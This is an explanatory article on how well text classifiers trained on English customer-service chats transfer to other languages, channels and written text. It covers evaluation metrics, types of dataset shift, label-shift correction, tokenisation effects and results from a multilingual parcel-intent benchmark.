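# How Well Text Classifiers Trained on English Customer-Service Conversations Work in Other Languages, Channels and Written Text

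## What does a good score on English customer-service chats show?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed list. Companies use classifiers on customer-service conversations to route people to the right team and to flag customers who are upset or about to leave. A classifier trained on English chats often scores high on other English chats. The company may then want to use it in a new country, on its phone line or on a backlog of emails, but the score doesn't measure how well the classifier works in any of those settings.

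### What the classifier puts out

A customer might write in a chat, "It's been nine days and I still don't have my parcel. Where is it?" The intent (what the customer wants done) is parcel tracking, the dialogue act (what the message does in the conversation) is stating a request, and the emotion is annoyance. Classifying each of these is a separate task with its own list of labels, and a company may run a classifier for only one of them.

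Real label lists range from a handful to dozens. The logistics company J&T Express sorts customer messages into 17 intents, including tracking, fee disputes and compensation claims (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026, *From Synthetic to Native*). *NATCS* (Gung, Moeng and colleagues, 2023) used five dialogue-act labels. They cover asking for or stating a request, and asking for, giving or confirming a detail such as an account number. Small talk and apologies got no label, which left about 72% of turns in real calls unlabelled.

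Most classifiers in the research literature use an encoder, a model that turns the message into a long list of numbers called a vector. A final layer computes a score for each label from that vector, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match labels that people have assigned to example messages. The newer alternative is to instruct a language model in words. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), the model is told to return exactly one of 27 intents. J&T Express has been moving its live system from encoders to small language models, according to He and colleagues. With either method, an out-of-scope message (one that fits no label on the list) still gets one of the labels unless the list includes "none of these".

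People supply the labels, so every score measures agreement with those people. This matters little for parcel intents, where pairs of annotators at J&T Express agreed on 95% of the messages that both had labelled. It matters more for emotion. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) collected 2,148 written customer-service chats for *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* and measured annotator agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.96 for gratitude but only 0.32 for annoyance. When the customers labelled their own first conversation, their labels agreed with the annotators' at about 0.21. A classifier trained on such annotations predicts what an outside reader would call the message, which only loosely matches what the customer felt.

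### How developers split the data

Developers cannot test a classifier fairly on the messages it trained on, so they split the labelled conversations into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model, the development set to choose between versions, and the test set, which they hold back until the end, to calculate the published score. The 20:1:1 split used by He and colleagues leaves fewer than 1,500 of roughly 30,000 messages for the test.

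Turns from one conversation resemble each other, so the safe practice is to put each conversation entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. *The Neighbour's Label* (Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers split conversations up, using models that predict the next turn's dialogue act from the five turns before it. If a developer cuts conversations into overlapping stretches and shuffles them before dividing the data, the training set can contain the stretch just before a test item, along with its label. A model that copies that label is right only when the speaker continues with the same act.

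Such a leak does not necessarily inflate the score. In the researchers' three collections of conversations, speakers switched acts in 77% to 90% of cases. When the researchers planted the leak on purpose, a simple word-count classifier improved where speakers continued the same act and got worse where they switched, in all three collections. Two language models given examples from the test conversation showed the same pattern, but their overall accuracy rose or fell by no more than five points. A fine-tuned encoder showed no detectable effect, so the damage depends on the model. We can't easily tell how many published scores have this problem. Of 78 studies that Amini and colleagues reviewed, 4 reported splitting by stretch and 22 did not clearly report what they had split.

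A simpler fault is duplication between the training and test data. *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* (2026) found that 134 of the 1,000 test conversations in DailyDialog, a widely used English collection, were word-for-word copies of training conversations. Labat and colleagues kept each conversation whole and also put everything a participant wrote into the same set, so that no customer's habits of phrasing could appear in both the training and test data.

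### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of test messages that the classifier labels correctly. It can be high even when the classifier fails at the task the company bought it for. The table below shows invented results from a test on 1,000 chats, most of them about parcels.

| Intent | Messages with this intent | Times the classifier gave this label | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
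| Track a parcel | 900 | 959 | 890 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Get a refund | 70 | 36 | 28 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Cancel a contract | 30 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

For an intent such as "cancel", precision is the share of messages the classifier labelled "cancel" that really were cancellation requests. Recall is the share of all cancellation requests that it labelled "cancel". F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each intent, so 30 messages about cancellations count as much as 900 about parcels.

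Here the classifier's accuracy is 92.1% (921 out of 1,000), while a program that answered "track a parcel" to everything would have scored 90%. Macro-F1 is 0.55, and the classifier missed 27 of the 30 customers who were leaving.

Accuracy also changes when the mix of messages changes, even if the classifier handles each kind as well as before. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, describes it as strictly tied to how common each class is in the data. If a price rise changed the mix to 600 parcels, 100 refunds and 300 cancellations, accuracy would fall to about 66% with the recall values in the table. Macro-F1 can change too, because precision depends on the mix. Of the common scores Opitz analyses, only the average of the recalls stays the same.

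The gap between accuracy and macro-F1 depends on the task. For English emotion labels, the classifier of Labat and colleagues reached 73.9% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.44, because neutral messages dominate and the rarer emotions are hard to classify. The best fine-tuned model that He and colleagues tested on the 17 parcel intents had 93.9% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.93.

When every message has exactly one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy. Macro-F1 has two formulas. One averages the F1 values of the classes, which gives 0.55 for the table above. The other averages precision and recall over the classes first and then combines the two averages, which gives 0.60. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) showed that the two formulas can rank classifiers differently, and that the second can give too high a score to a classifier that is heavily biased towards some labels. It recommends averaging the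 F1 values.

### What the score covers

A test set is a sample, so a careful report gives a confidence interval with the score. For accuracy *p* on *n* independent messages, the usual 95% interval is roughly *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 92.1% on 1,000 messages that comes to 90.4% to 93.8%. If the messages came from only a hundred conversations the true interval would be wider, because turns within a conversation are not independent. (Amini and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole conversations.)

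The interval shows only how much the score would change with another sample drawn in the same way. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and shows that the second needs a wider interval. Even the wider interval applies only to similar questions, so an interval computed from English chats gives no information about accuracy on Spanish chats or phone calls. Doubling the number of English chats in the test set makes the interval narrower but doesn't change this.

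Drawing the test set at random from the same pool as the training set also hides a classifier's reliance on artefacts of that pool. Suppose the company's chat window inserts "Order no." at the top of every tracking request. A classifier could learn to look for those words and do well on the test, where they are equally reliable. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that random division in general can leave the same artefact in both sets. They use the term external validity for the further claim that a result holds for other people and circumstances, and they argue that this claim needs its own evidence.

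A classifier can score lower even on new text of the same kind it was trained on. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared scores on random splits with scores on fresh samples of similar text, such as news headlines from a later year, for seven language tasks. Scores were lower on the fresh samples in all seven. The drop was small for sorting headlines by genre, where the classifier made 68% fewer errors than random guessing on the random split and 62% fewer on the later headlines. For detecting whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words, the figure fell from 81% to 45%. The models date from 2020 or earlier and none of the tasks came from customer service, so the sizes of these drops do not carry over to customer-service chats, but scores there probably fall too. Testing on later data is a partial remedy. Amazon's *CS-BERT* (Wang, Fang and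 Reinspach, 2021) did this with chats from several weeks after the training period, but such a test still covers only the same company, language and channel.

### Language, channel and kind of text

A classifier's source setting is the conditions in which it was trained and tested, and its target setting is the conditions in which someone later uses it. Three differences between the two settings matter most here.

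A company may use a classifier trained on English customer-service chats on text that differs in language, channel or kind. The language differs if the chats are in Spanish, for example. The channel is how a customer makes contact: live chat, phone, email or social media. A phone call is still a conversation, but the classifier receives a transcript produced by speech-recognition software. Written text here means text that nobody composed as turns in a live conversation, such as tickets, posts and product reviews. An email differs from a chat in both channel and kind of text, and a Spanish email also differs in language. If a classifier does badly on Spanish emails, that result alone cannot show which difference caused the errors.

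Researchers use "dialogue" for quite different things, so it is easy to mistake the source setting too. Wang and colleagues state that their customer-service dialogues are typed chats in English and exclude emails and transcribed calls. Gung and colleagues' dialogues imitate phone calls. In one part, pairs of people acted out a call and transcribers wrote it down, and in the other, one person wrote both sides as if spoken aloud. *A benchmark for joint dialogue satisfaction, emotion recognition, and emotion state transition* (2026) describes 90,000 customer-service conversations transcribed from telecom call recordings by speech recognition. A classifier trained on calls would still need to be tested on typed chat.

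In the five real call centres that Gung and colleagues examined, conversations averaged between 53 and 100 turns, against 14 to 22 in four older public datasets. They also trained the same type of dialogue-act classifier on different data and scored each version on real calls. Training on the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, a large collection of template-based written exchanges between a user and a bot, gave an F1 of 32 out of 100. Training on their own imitation calls gave 54, and training on real calls from the same domain gave 64. Some of that gap must come from the artificial templates rather than the channel, and the encoder dates from 2019. Still, a product description could call both the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset and the imitation calls "English customer dialogue".

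### Zero-shot and few-shot results

Researchers test classifiers in new settings with two kinds of experiment. Zero-shot transfer means using the classifier in a target setting without any labelled examples from it. *OneAligner* (2022) describes the standard procedure for languages, in which the researcher trains a multilingual model on the task in the source language and then tests it directly in the target language. Few-shot adaptation means retraining all or part of the classifier on a handful of labelled examples per class from the target setting. A company that uses its English classifier in Mexico without retraining it is doing zero-shot transfer. Few-shot studies show how well the classifier might work after the company pays people to label some Mexican chats and retrains it on them, and those scores will usually be higher.

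Papers on "cross-lingual transfer" report results with no training examples in the target language (zero-shot), with a few (few-shot), or both, though "a few" can mean thousands. *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Phrase Break Prediction with Multilingual Language Model* (2023), on predicting where a speaker pauses, uses from 4 to 4,096 examples in its few-shot condition. *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Multilingual Task Oriented Dialog* (2018) found that the best transfer method depended on how much target-language data was available. Machine translation of the English training data worked best when there was none.

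Labelled target data can also affect a result when researchers use it to choose among the many versions of a model that training produces. *Model Selection for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2020) describes the standard practice as choosing the version that scores best on source-language development data. If researchers choose by score on labelled target-language data instead, the model has still trained on no target examples, but a company without such data could not count on reproducing the result. *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?* (2023), which studies models that write text, treats a score obtained this way as an upper bound on true zero-shot transfer.

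"Zero-shot" also has meanings that involve no change of setting. Labat and colleagues use it for a language model that receives an instruction without examples, and Wang and colleagues use it for a pretrained model that has had no further training on the task. Neither result shows how well a classifier works in another language or channel. A reader can check a zero-shot claim by counting the labelled examples from the target setting that were used to train the model, write the prompt or choose the model.

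The test by He and colleagues is stricter than most. For languages such as Indonesian and Chinese, they ruled out labelled examples, translated training data and any tuning of the prompt in the target language, and they chose their models using only the source languages, which were English, Spanish and Arabic. Because there were three source languages, even this test does not isolate how a classifier trained on English alone would perform.

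## Why does accuracy fall on unfamiliar kinds of input?

A classifier learns which patterns in a message go with which label in its source setting. In a target setting, the messages may look different, the labels may occur in different proportions, or the same message may need a different label. These changes cause different errors and need different remedies.

### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* be a message and *y* its correct label. Then p(*x*) is how often message *x* occurs, p(*y*) is how common label *y* is, and p(*y* | *x*) is the probability that label *y* is right for message *x*. The reverse, p(*x* | *y*), is how often customers whose intent is *y* write *x*. A small s or t marks the source or target setting. Researchers used many names for the same changes between settings until Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) proposed standard definitions in *A unifying view on dataset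 shift in classification*.

Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur between training and use, while the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. For example, chat customers write "where's my parcel" and email customers write "I am writing to enquire about the above order". Both are tracking requests in either channel, but the second is rare in chat, so a classifier trained on chat has had few examples of it to learn from.

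Label shift means that pₛ(*y*) ≠ pₜ(*y*) while pₛ(*x* | *y*) = pₜ(*x* | *y*). In the earlier example, the price rise that made cancellations ten times as common causes label shift if customers still ask to cancel in the same words.

Under concept shift, the probability of a label given the same input differs between the source and target data (pₛ(*y* | *x*) ≠ pₜ(*y* | *x*)). For example, "I want to cancel" means ending a contract at a phone company but calling off an order at a shop. Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider this the hardest of the three kinds of shift. Their strict definition also requires the distribution of inputs, p(*x*), to stay the same, which is rare when the company changes.

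The definitions overlap a little, because label shift also changes p(*y* | *x*) for ambiguous messages, as the table of shifts in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows. For example, "I've had enough of this" is more likely to be a cancellation when more people are cancelling. But under label shift, this change follows from the class proportions alone, so a formula can correct it.

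A company often can't tell which shift it faces. If the word "cancelar" appears more often in its Mexican chats than it expected, more customers may be leaving, or Mexican customers may use the word for other things. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under the paper's assumptions, nobody can distinguish label shift from covariate shift using the data alone. Concept shift between languages is even harder to identify. If Spanish messages never occur in the source setting, pₛ(*y* | *x*) is undefined for a Spanish message and can't be compared with its value in the target setting. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, avoid this problem by pairing each source input with nearby target inputs and comparing the labels across pairs. This requires labelled data from both settings.

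### What a change in proportions does

Suppose a classifier flags upset customers with 90% recall and 95% specificity. Specificity is the share of the other customers that it correctly leaves alone. The company tested it on a complaints chat, where one message in five came from an upset customer, and now runs it on general enquiries, where one in fifty does. Per 1,000 messages:

| | One in five upset | One in fifty upset |
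| --- | --- | --- |
| Upset customers | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 49 |
| Precision | 82% | 27% |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 94.9% |

Nearly three out of four flags are now false alarms, although the classifier identifies upset and calm customers exactly as well as before and its accuracy rises slightly. Precision is *r*π / (*r*π + (1 − *s*)(1 − π)), where *r* is recall, *s* is specificity and π is the share of upset customers.

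The calculation depends on recall and specificity staying the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that they do under label shift. The classifier's output depends only on the message, so if upset customers write the same messages as before, the classifier flags the same share of those messages.

A company that knows the new proportions can correct the classifier's probabilities without retraining it:

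pₜ(*y* | *x*) = *w*(*y*) pₛ(*y* | *x*) / Σₖ *w*(*k*) pₛ(*k* | *x*), where *w*(*y*) = pₜ(*y*) / pₛ(*y*)

The correction multiplies each label's probability by the label's new frequency divided by its old one, then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. If the share of messages from upset customers falls from one in five to one in fifty, "upset" gets a weight of 0.02/0.20 = 0.1 and "not upset" gets a weight of 0.98/0.80 = 1.225. A message that the classifier gave a 70% chance of being from an upset customer then has a corrected probability of 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.3675), or 16%, and is no longer flagged.

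The formula is valid only under label shift, where pₛ(*x* | *y*) = pₜ(*x* | *y*). It also requires the original probabilities to be accurate and every label in the target setting to occur in the training data. An intent that is new in Mexico has pₛ(*y*) = 0, so its weight is undefined.

If the company doesn't know the new proportions, it can estimate them from unlabelled messages. In the second column of the table, the classifier flags 6.7% of messages, and solving 0.067 = 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) gives π = 0.02, the true share. But a small drop in specificity can make the estimate much too high. If specificity has fallen from 95% to 93% because calm customers also write differently in the new setting, the classifier flags about 8.7% of messages and the same equation gives 4.3%, more than twice the true share.

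Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), tested a method that alternates between estimating the class proportions in new data and correcting the classifier's probabilities to match. They trained a small neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes. On test data where one class made up 10%, the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, and supplying the true proportions raised it to 94.0%. When the classes were equally common in the test data too, the correction made almost no difference.

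The gains look smaller in a recent test on text. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) describe a bank that passes a message to a human whenever its model is less than 90% confident. The bank chose that threshold when one message in ten was a complaint, but after an outage four in ten are. To study such shifts, they resampled five labelled datasets to change the class proportions. One model they tested was Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. Correction without labels reduced the average gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech. It had no significant effect on the other three datasets, including both intent datasets. Recalibrating on labelled examples reduced the gap far more.

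When the language changes, label shift usually occurs alongside other differences. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) cites a study of discourse parsing, which splits a document into spans and labels how they relate. The splitting transferred reasonably well to another language, but the relation labels became much less accurate. The researchers attributed this drop partly to different proportions of relations in the two collections, and the formula could correct only that part of it.

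### A general bound on the error

For the general case, the best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let *h* be a classifier that answers yes or no, and let εₛ(*h*) and εₜ(*h*) be the shares of source and target messages that it gets wrong. Then:

εₜ(*h*) ≤ εₛ(*h*) + ½*d* + λ

The first term, εₛ(*h*), is the ordinary error on English test chats.

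The divergence *d* measures how different the source and target messages are for classifiers of this type. Two such classifiers may disagree with each other at different rates on source messages and on target messages, and *d* is twice the largest gap between those rates over all possible pairs of classifiers. Measuring disagreement doesn't require correct labels, so in principle a company can estimate *d* from unlabelled text.

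The last term, λ, captures concept shift and is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier of this type could reach. If two companies receive identical messages but give opposite labels to 30% of them, every classifier gets each of those messages wrong for one of the companies, so λ is at least 0.3.

To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the classifier that achieves λ. On a target message, *h* can be wrong only if *h*\* is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½*d* higher on target messages than on source messages. On source messages, they disagree only when one of them is wrong, which happens at most εₛ(*h*) + εₛ(*h*\*) of the time. Adding these terms gives the bound, because the source and target errors of *h*\* sum to λ.

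The bound shows what can go wrong after a good English score, but it rarely predicts how far accuracy will fall, mainly because *d* covers the worst pair of classifiers rather than the one in use. If a classifier of the same type could separate English messages from Spanish ones perfectly, which is easy from the words alone, then ½*d* reaches its maximum of 1. The bound then allows an error of 100% or more, even if the actual classifier does well in Spanish. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, call such bounds usually vacuous in real settings. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, also attribute this to the theory covering a whole class of classifiers rather than the one the user wants to know about.

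The terms are also hard to estimate. Estimating λ requires labelled target data, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of it would not need to transfer a classifier. Estimating *d* from samples adds an error term that can be far larger than the other terms. In their experiment on Amazon reviews, which used classifiers with 1,600 word features and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product category, this extra term comes to 9 or 10, although the error itself cannot exceed 1. They left out both this term and λ, and stated that the resulting curves were not numerical estimates of the true error.

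Ben-David and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on one category of reviews and tested them on clothing reviews. Errors were higher when the training category was easier to tell apart from clothing. Measuring how easily two kinds of text can be told apart may therefore help a company guess which of several target settings is riskiest, but not whether accuracy there will be 85% or 60%.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why no training method can guarantee accuracy on unfamiliar input without some assumption about how the source and target data are related. For example, customers of two target companies might use a product name that never occurs in the English chats. Messages with that name are refund requests at one company and cancellations at the other. The English data are the same in both cases, so whatever the classifier learns from them, it will misclassify these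 messages for at least one of the companies.

### Unfamiliar pieces and distant vectors

A classifier can lose accuracy in another language because of how its tokeniser splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *Tokka-Bench* (2026), the tokeniser of OpenAI's gpt-oss averages 1.3 tokens per word in English, 1.5 in French and 1.7 in German. The older GPT-2 tokeniser averages 7.5 tokens per word in Hindi. A model has to work out the meaning of a word split into so many tokens from fragments that also occur in many unrelated words.

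A low token count can be worse than a high one, because it can mean that the words have been lost. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) tested mBERT, a multilingual encoder from 2018, on Odia, an Indian language with its own script. mBERT used only 1.10 tokens per word, fewer than for text in the Latin alphabet, but 87.9% of those tokens were the marker for "unknown" because its vocabulary contains no Odia. Later training of the classifier cannot recover the lost words. TinyLlama, a small language model, broke one script into raw bytes at 22.6 tokens per word, which preserves the information but makes the input much longer. Neither model raised an error, so a classifier built on mBERT would still assign intents to messages made up mostly of "unknown" markers.

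If the tokens survive, the model still has to place messages with the same meaning close together. The final layer of a classifier trained on English has learned which regions of the vector space belong to which intent. If "¿Dónde está mi paquete?" lands far from "Where is my parcel?", it may land in the region for refunds. (Fine-tuning on English can itself move these vectors.)

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) isolates this effect with bilingual models trained on arithmetic. In models that had learned both addition and subtraction, the vectors for zero matched across the two languages, but those for other answers did not. Classifiers trained in one language and tested in the other were right 81% of the time when recognising sums equal to 0, but only 52% of the time for sums equal to 1, hardly better than guessing. Arithmetic is very different from customer messages, but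 the experiment shows that a classifier can transfer between languages for some labels and fail for others.

The pattern is less consistent for ordinary languages. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) studied language models that receive labelled examples in one language and answer in another. The results correlated much more strongly with how similarly the model represented the two languages than with their linguistic similarity. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* likewise calls the relatedness of languages an inconsistent predictor, so a company can't assume that its classifier will work in Dutch because Dutch resembles English.

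Bringing the vectors of different languages closer together inside the model isn't a dependable way to improve accuracy either. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, did this for four language pairs in XLM-R, another multilingual encoder. Measures of closeness did not reliably predict whether the change would help or hurt classification. The adjustments that align two languages were often almost unrelated to those that improve classification.

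### Cues that disappear

Even within English, a classifier can fail because it relies on particular words. Ben-David and colleagues note that a sentiment classifier trained on reviews of one kind of product is likely to miss words that matter for another. In their examples, "hackneyed" describes the characters in a book and "defective" describes the lid of a kitchen product. A single classifier trained on both vocabularies would probably do well on both products, so λ in the bound is small and the problem is covariate shift.

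Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Benchmarking the Covariate Shift Robustness of Open-world Intent Classification Approaches*, matched intent labels across six public English datasets, trained classifiers on one dataset's messages and tested them on messages with the same intents from the others. For example, the training data might contain "how does the weather feel" and the new test "should i take my raincoat with me now". In the harder of their two benchmarks, which has 14 intents, macro-F1 fell by 16 to 33 points, depending on the method. Accuracy fell by only 7 to 13 points, partly because the original and new tests included the same 1,000 out-of-scope messages.

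An option to reject out-of-scope messages made one classifier less accurate on reworded questions about dates. The classifier mislabelled 2 of the 30 questions without the option and 24 with it. Unfamiliar wording lowered its confidence, and the system discarded valid questions as out of scope. A company that adds a "none of these" label as a safeguard could end up rejecting valid customer emails in the same way.

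These experiments used BERT, an English encoder from 2018, and most of the messages were commands to a voice assistant, so the sizes of the effects may differ for current models and customer service. Khosla and Gangadharaiah also cite a 2020 study by Larson and colleagues that tested reliance on keywords more directly. Crowd workers paraphrased test messages without using certain words, and classifiers trained on the standard data performed poorly on the paraphrases. Phone transcripts lack other cues, such as punctuation, and contain fillers such as "um".

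### Missing turns and long inputs

Some messages have no clear label on their own. "Yes, please" is a cancellation after "Shall I close your account?" and a tracking request after "Would you like a delivery update?" A classifier that receives the earlier turns can tell these apart. If the new channel omits those turns or supplies them in another format, the classifier can only rely on how often each meaning occurred in training. This amounts to concept shift in the text the classifier receives, even though the customers' language hasn't changed, because the same "yes, please" calls for a different label on a line where agents mostly handle cancellations.

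Long inputs can also lower accuracy, because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens and software usually cuts off the rest. At the English rate of 1.3 tokens per word, 512 tokens hold about 390 words. At 7.5 tokens per word they hold 68, and at 22.6 only 23. An English chat message fits easily, but a long email may not, and if the customer explains the whole problem before asking for a refund, the request may be cut off. At ten words a turn, the real calls that Gung and colleagues examined would average between 530 and 1,000 words, so the first 512 tokens might include little beyond the greeting and the security questions. Newer language models accept far longer inputs, which avoids the cutoff, but finding one request in a long conversation is still difficult.

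### Labels that mean something else

A classifier that interprets every message correctly can still score badly if the new company defines its labels differently. Among the datasets that Khosla and Gangadharaiah matched, two have a single label for questions about the date or the time, and a third has a separate label for each. Similarly, one company may file customer requests for a partial credit under refunds, while another files them under billing disputes. A classifier trained on the first company's labels will then be marked wrong on these requests at the second.

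Classifiers are more likely to lose accuracy on emotion labels, because these depend on what people consider normal. Annotators may label "I expect an answer today" as annoyed where customers usually soften their requests, and as businesslike where they don't. Labat and colleagues' annotators agreed only weakly about annoyance even within one set of chats, so annotators in another country may well use a different threshold for it.

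Better tokenisers, closer vectors and longer inputs don't help when the other company's labelling rules differ, because the English data contain no information about those rules. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* notes more generally that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how inputs relate to labels. The company needs people to label some messages from the new setting under the rules that apply there.

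## How well does the classifier work in other languages?

How much accuracy a classifier loses in a new language depends mostly on the model and the language. In a 2026 test on messages to a parcel company, one model trained on three languages scored less than a point lower in Chinese than in its training languages, while another, also trained on three, scored more than 70 points lower in Thai. Tests of classifiers trained only on English show larger and more uneven losses, though most used old models or very little training data. There is only limited evidence for labels other than intent.

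### A test on parcel queries

He and colleagues published their benchmark in March 2026. They started with about 600,000 customer-service records from J&T Express and removed personal details, bot templates, duplicates and messages without a clear intent. This left about 30,000 queries, each a single message rather than a conversation. They trained models on queries in English, Spanish and Arabic, then tested them zero-shot in Chinese, Indonesian and Thai.

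The table shows percent accuracy on the 17 intents for queries that the researchers call native rather than translated. mmBERT is a multilingual encoder from 2025. Google's Gemma models and Alibaba's Qwen are small language models that the researchers fine-tuned to output an intent.

| Model | Training languages | Chinese | Indonesian | Thai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mBERT | 91.4 | 65.1 | 51.6 | 18.8 |
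| XLM-R | 91.8 | 85.6 | 88.7 | 82.6 |
| mmBERT | 93.2 | 87.5 | 89.9 | 83.8 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 93.1 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 84.9 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 93.5 | 91.7 | 85.0 | 84.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 93.9 | 93.3 | 89.9 | 86.4 |

mBERT is 2.5 points behind Gemma 3 1B in the training languages but 67.5 points behind in Thai. A company that compared the two models on its existing languages would have had almost no warning of the gap in Thai. One possible cause is that mBERT's tokeniser handles Thai badly, as it does Odia.

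Even the best model makes about 14 errors per 100 messages in Thai, compared with 6 in its training languages. Its macro-F1 falls from 0.93 to 0.84, which suggests that performance drops slightly more on rarer intents. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 674 messages per new language, so a score near 86% would have a 95% margin of error of about ±2.6 points. The gap between Thai and the training languages is much larger than that margin, but many of the gaps between models are not.

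These figures are probably too optimistic for a classifier trained only on English, because a model trained to label English, Spanish and Arabic messages can't rely on English words alone. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) found that language models fine-tuned on several languages transferred to others substantially better than models fine-tuned on English. It tested them on MASSIVE, a collection of voice-assistant commands in 51 languages. The task was picking out details such as dates rather than choosing an intent, but the same probably holds for intents.

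Half of the 1,300 test queries in the training languages are in Spanish and only a quarter are in English, so the score for those languages doesn't measure performance in English alone. A live classifier would also receive the unclear messages that the researchers removed, so its accuracy would probably be lower in every language.

Broader labels sometimes reduce the loss. The 17 intents fall into 13 groups, so that asking about a fee and disputing a charge, for example, count as the same. XLM-R was 9 points less accurate in Thai than in the training languages on the 17 intents, but only 5 points less accurate on the 13 groups. Gemma 3 1B lost about 7 points either way. He and colleagues describe Gemma 3 1B as consistently the best model, but XLM-R scored higher on native Thai queries when the 13 groups were used (89.3% against 87.7%).

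### Fine-tuned models and prompted models

Instead of training a classifier, a company could prompt a large commercial model with the definition of each intent and a few examples. He et al. tested three models this way in English, Spanish and Arabic. Accuracy on the 17 intents was 92.2% for ByteDance's Seed-1.8, 91.2% for Alibaba's Qwen-Max-Preview and 90.9% for DeepSeek V3.2. The much smaller Gemma 3 1B, which was trained on the company's own labelled queries, reached 93.9%.

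On the 13 broader groups, Qwen-Max-Preview scored 94.8% and Gemma 3 1B scored 95.0%, though Qwen had a slightly higher macro-F1. The prompted models may therefore interpret the messages about as accurately as Gemma, but make more mistakes where J&T Express separates two similar intents. A longer or better prompt might prevent some of those mistakes. The comparison covers only the three training languages, so it doesn't show which approach loses less accuracy in Thai.

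Prompting works much worse with weaker models and long lists of labels. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), 41 models with downloadable weights averaged 43.2% on the 60 intents in MASSIVE when the prompt contained no examples. That average covers models of very different quality and doesn't compare languages.

He and colleagues also argue that small language models now compete with encoders of similar size. On the 17 intents, Gemma 3 270M beat mmBERT by 1.5 points in Chinese and 1.0 in Thai, but was 3.0 points behind in Indonesian. *mmBERT* (2025), the paper that introduced the encoder, found that encoders did clearly better on other tasks. On XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another, Gemma 3 270M scored 69.0, much worse than even the small version of mmBERT. Because the results are mixed, a company would have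 to try both kinds of model on its own messages.

### Do translated tests overstate accuracy?

A company with no Thai chats could translate its English test set into Thai and measure the classifier's accuracy on the translation. Researchers often use similar tests. According to *Intent Classification on Low-Resource Languages with Query Similarity Search* (2025), two common intent benchmarks, MASSIVE and the nine-language MultiATIS++, are translations of English datasets.

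Real customers use shorthand, slang and misspellings, which translation systems tend to replace with standard wording. One English message in the logistics benchmark reads, "Do you have an API for automating shipments?" The machine-translated Chinese version is stiff and formal, and its word for "shipments" can also mean email. The native version is a plainly worded request for an interface that sends parcels automatically.

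He and colleagues conclude that translated tests "substantially overestimate" accuracy on native queries. The gap in their results is consistent but small. Accuracy was higher on the translated queries in 42 of 45 comparisons, which covered six models, three languages and up to three versions of the task. Thirty of those 42 gaps are between one and three points, and the largest is 3.3. On the 17 intents, the average gap is 1.5 points in accuracy and 1.9 in macro-F1, so rare intents are affected a little more.

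For Gemma 3 1B in Chinese, the error rate is 5.2% on translated queries and 6.7% on native ones. This 1.5-point difference means nearly 30% more errors, and whether that is a lot depends on how many errors the company can tolerate. The loss from moving to Thai or from using mBERT is much larger.

Another problem is that the researchers translated only messages that GPT and Gemini had both labelled correctly, which removed many of the hard ones. If the native set still contains hard messages, part of the gap comes from this filter and not from translation, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

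The native set may consist largely of machine translations that staff rewrote in the words customers use. The paper describes the native set as customer messages held back from training, but it also describes a set of these rewrites, and the Chinese example looks like one of them. If the native set is mostly rewrites, the filter made both sets easier, and accuracy on messages that Chinese or Thai customers wrote themselves could be lower than either score.

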